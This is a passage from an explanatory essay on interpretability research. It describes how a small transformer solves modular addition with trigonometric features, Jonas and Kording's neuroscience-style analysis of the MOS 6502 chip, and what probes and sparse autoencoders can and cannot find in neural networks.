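The standard example of the third tier is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the hand passes the top once and 150 − 113 = 37. In 2023 Nanda and others trained a one-layer transformer on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and got the others wrong. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right, an improvement researchers call "grokking".

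Nanda's group worked out what the trained network does. It turns each number n into an angle,

θₙ = 2πkn/113,

where k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles for the two numbers, a and b, using rules from school trigonometry such as

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others. With k = 1 the difference is tiny. In the example, 36 and 38 would each score about 0.998. The network adds up the scores for several values of k. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one value usually scores much lower for another, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. When the researchers removed these values of k from the network's calculations, it failed, and when they removed everything else, it did slightly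 better than before.

This is strong evidence that the network stopped relying on memory and found a general method. It seems less clear that the network understands addition, since the domino machine had a general method for testing primes without understanding them. The network can't apply its method to a clock with 114 hours, explain the method, or notice that a problem about days of the week has the same form. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that their tiers describe parts of a model, and that a larger model might connect such a part with others. But since a language model's mechanisms run in parallel, as they also argue, finding one good circuit doesn't show that the model used it for a particular answer.

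### A chip with nothing hidden

Inspection has worked best where researchers already had a good idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked what happens without that advantage. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game console of the 1970s. Enthusiasts had photographed a chip under a microscope and traced every connection between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). A computer could use this wiring to simulate the chip exactly and run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, recording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

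Jonas and Kording analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. One analysis sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. They also disabled the transistors one at a time, as a counterpart to studies of brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others.

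A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs may be part of a circuit that adds two numbers, which other games don't use, so it isn't necessarily specific to Donkey Kong. The researchers also recorded how individual transistors and groups of them behaved over time. They found plenty of structure, but it didn't explain how the chip works.

Engineers do have such an account, and many students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, perhaps by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers, before fetching the next one. The account describes adders and registers and mostly ignores individual transistors.

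The data from the chip are a state-by-state account, like the café table, but this account exists and is complete. The researchers could also change any part of the chip and run it again. They still didn't work out the higher-level explanation from the data, even though it was true and other people already knew it. The same could easily happen with a language model, even though its developers can record all its weights and activations.

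### What better methods can find

This pessimism is partly a result of the methods. An electronics engineer with the same wiring diagram would look for groups of transistors that act as logic gates, then for groups of gates that add, and would probably make good progress. Jonas and Kording admit that whole video games were a poor choice of task, because they use so much of the chip at once. They say that disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step. The modular-addition network is almost exactly that case, and the researchers did work out its method. Jonas and Kording also did not regard the problem as hopeless, and proposed that scientists test their methods on systems they already understand, such as the chip, before trusting them on brains.

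The Othello and addition studies make this reply convincing for small networks with well-defined tasks. It is harder to find something that nobody has thought to look for. Li and colleagues knew that the network might represent the board, but they missed the simple form of that representation because they looked for black and white pieces. A probe can find only a quantity that someone has named, as Liu and colleagues point out about force.

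Some newer methods don't require researchers to name what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each pattern will correspond to one concept. Researchers used this method to find the Golden Gate Bridge pattern and millions of others. On the Othello network, an early attempt found only 9 of 180 board features, according to a 2024 report cited by Cao and colleagues. Later autoencoders have recovered more. Researchers can count the features still missing in Othello because they know the full set, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model to check against.
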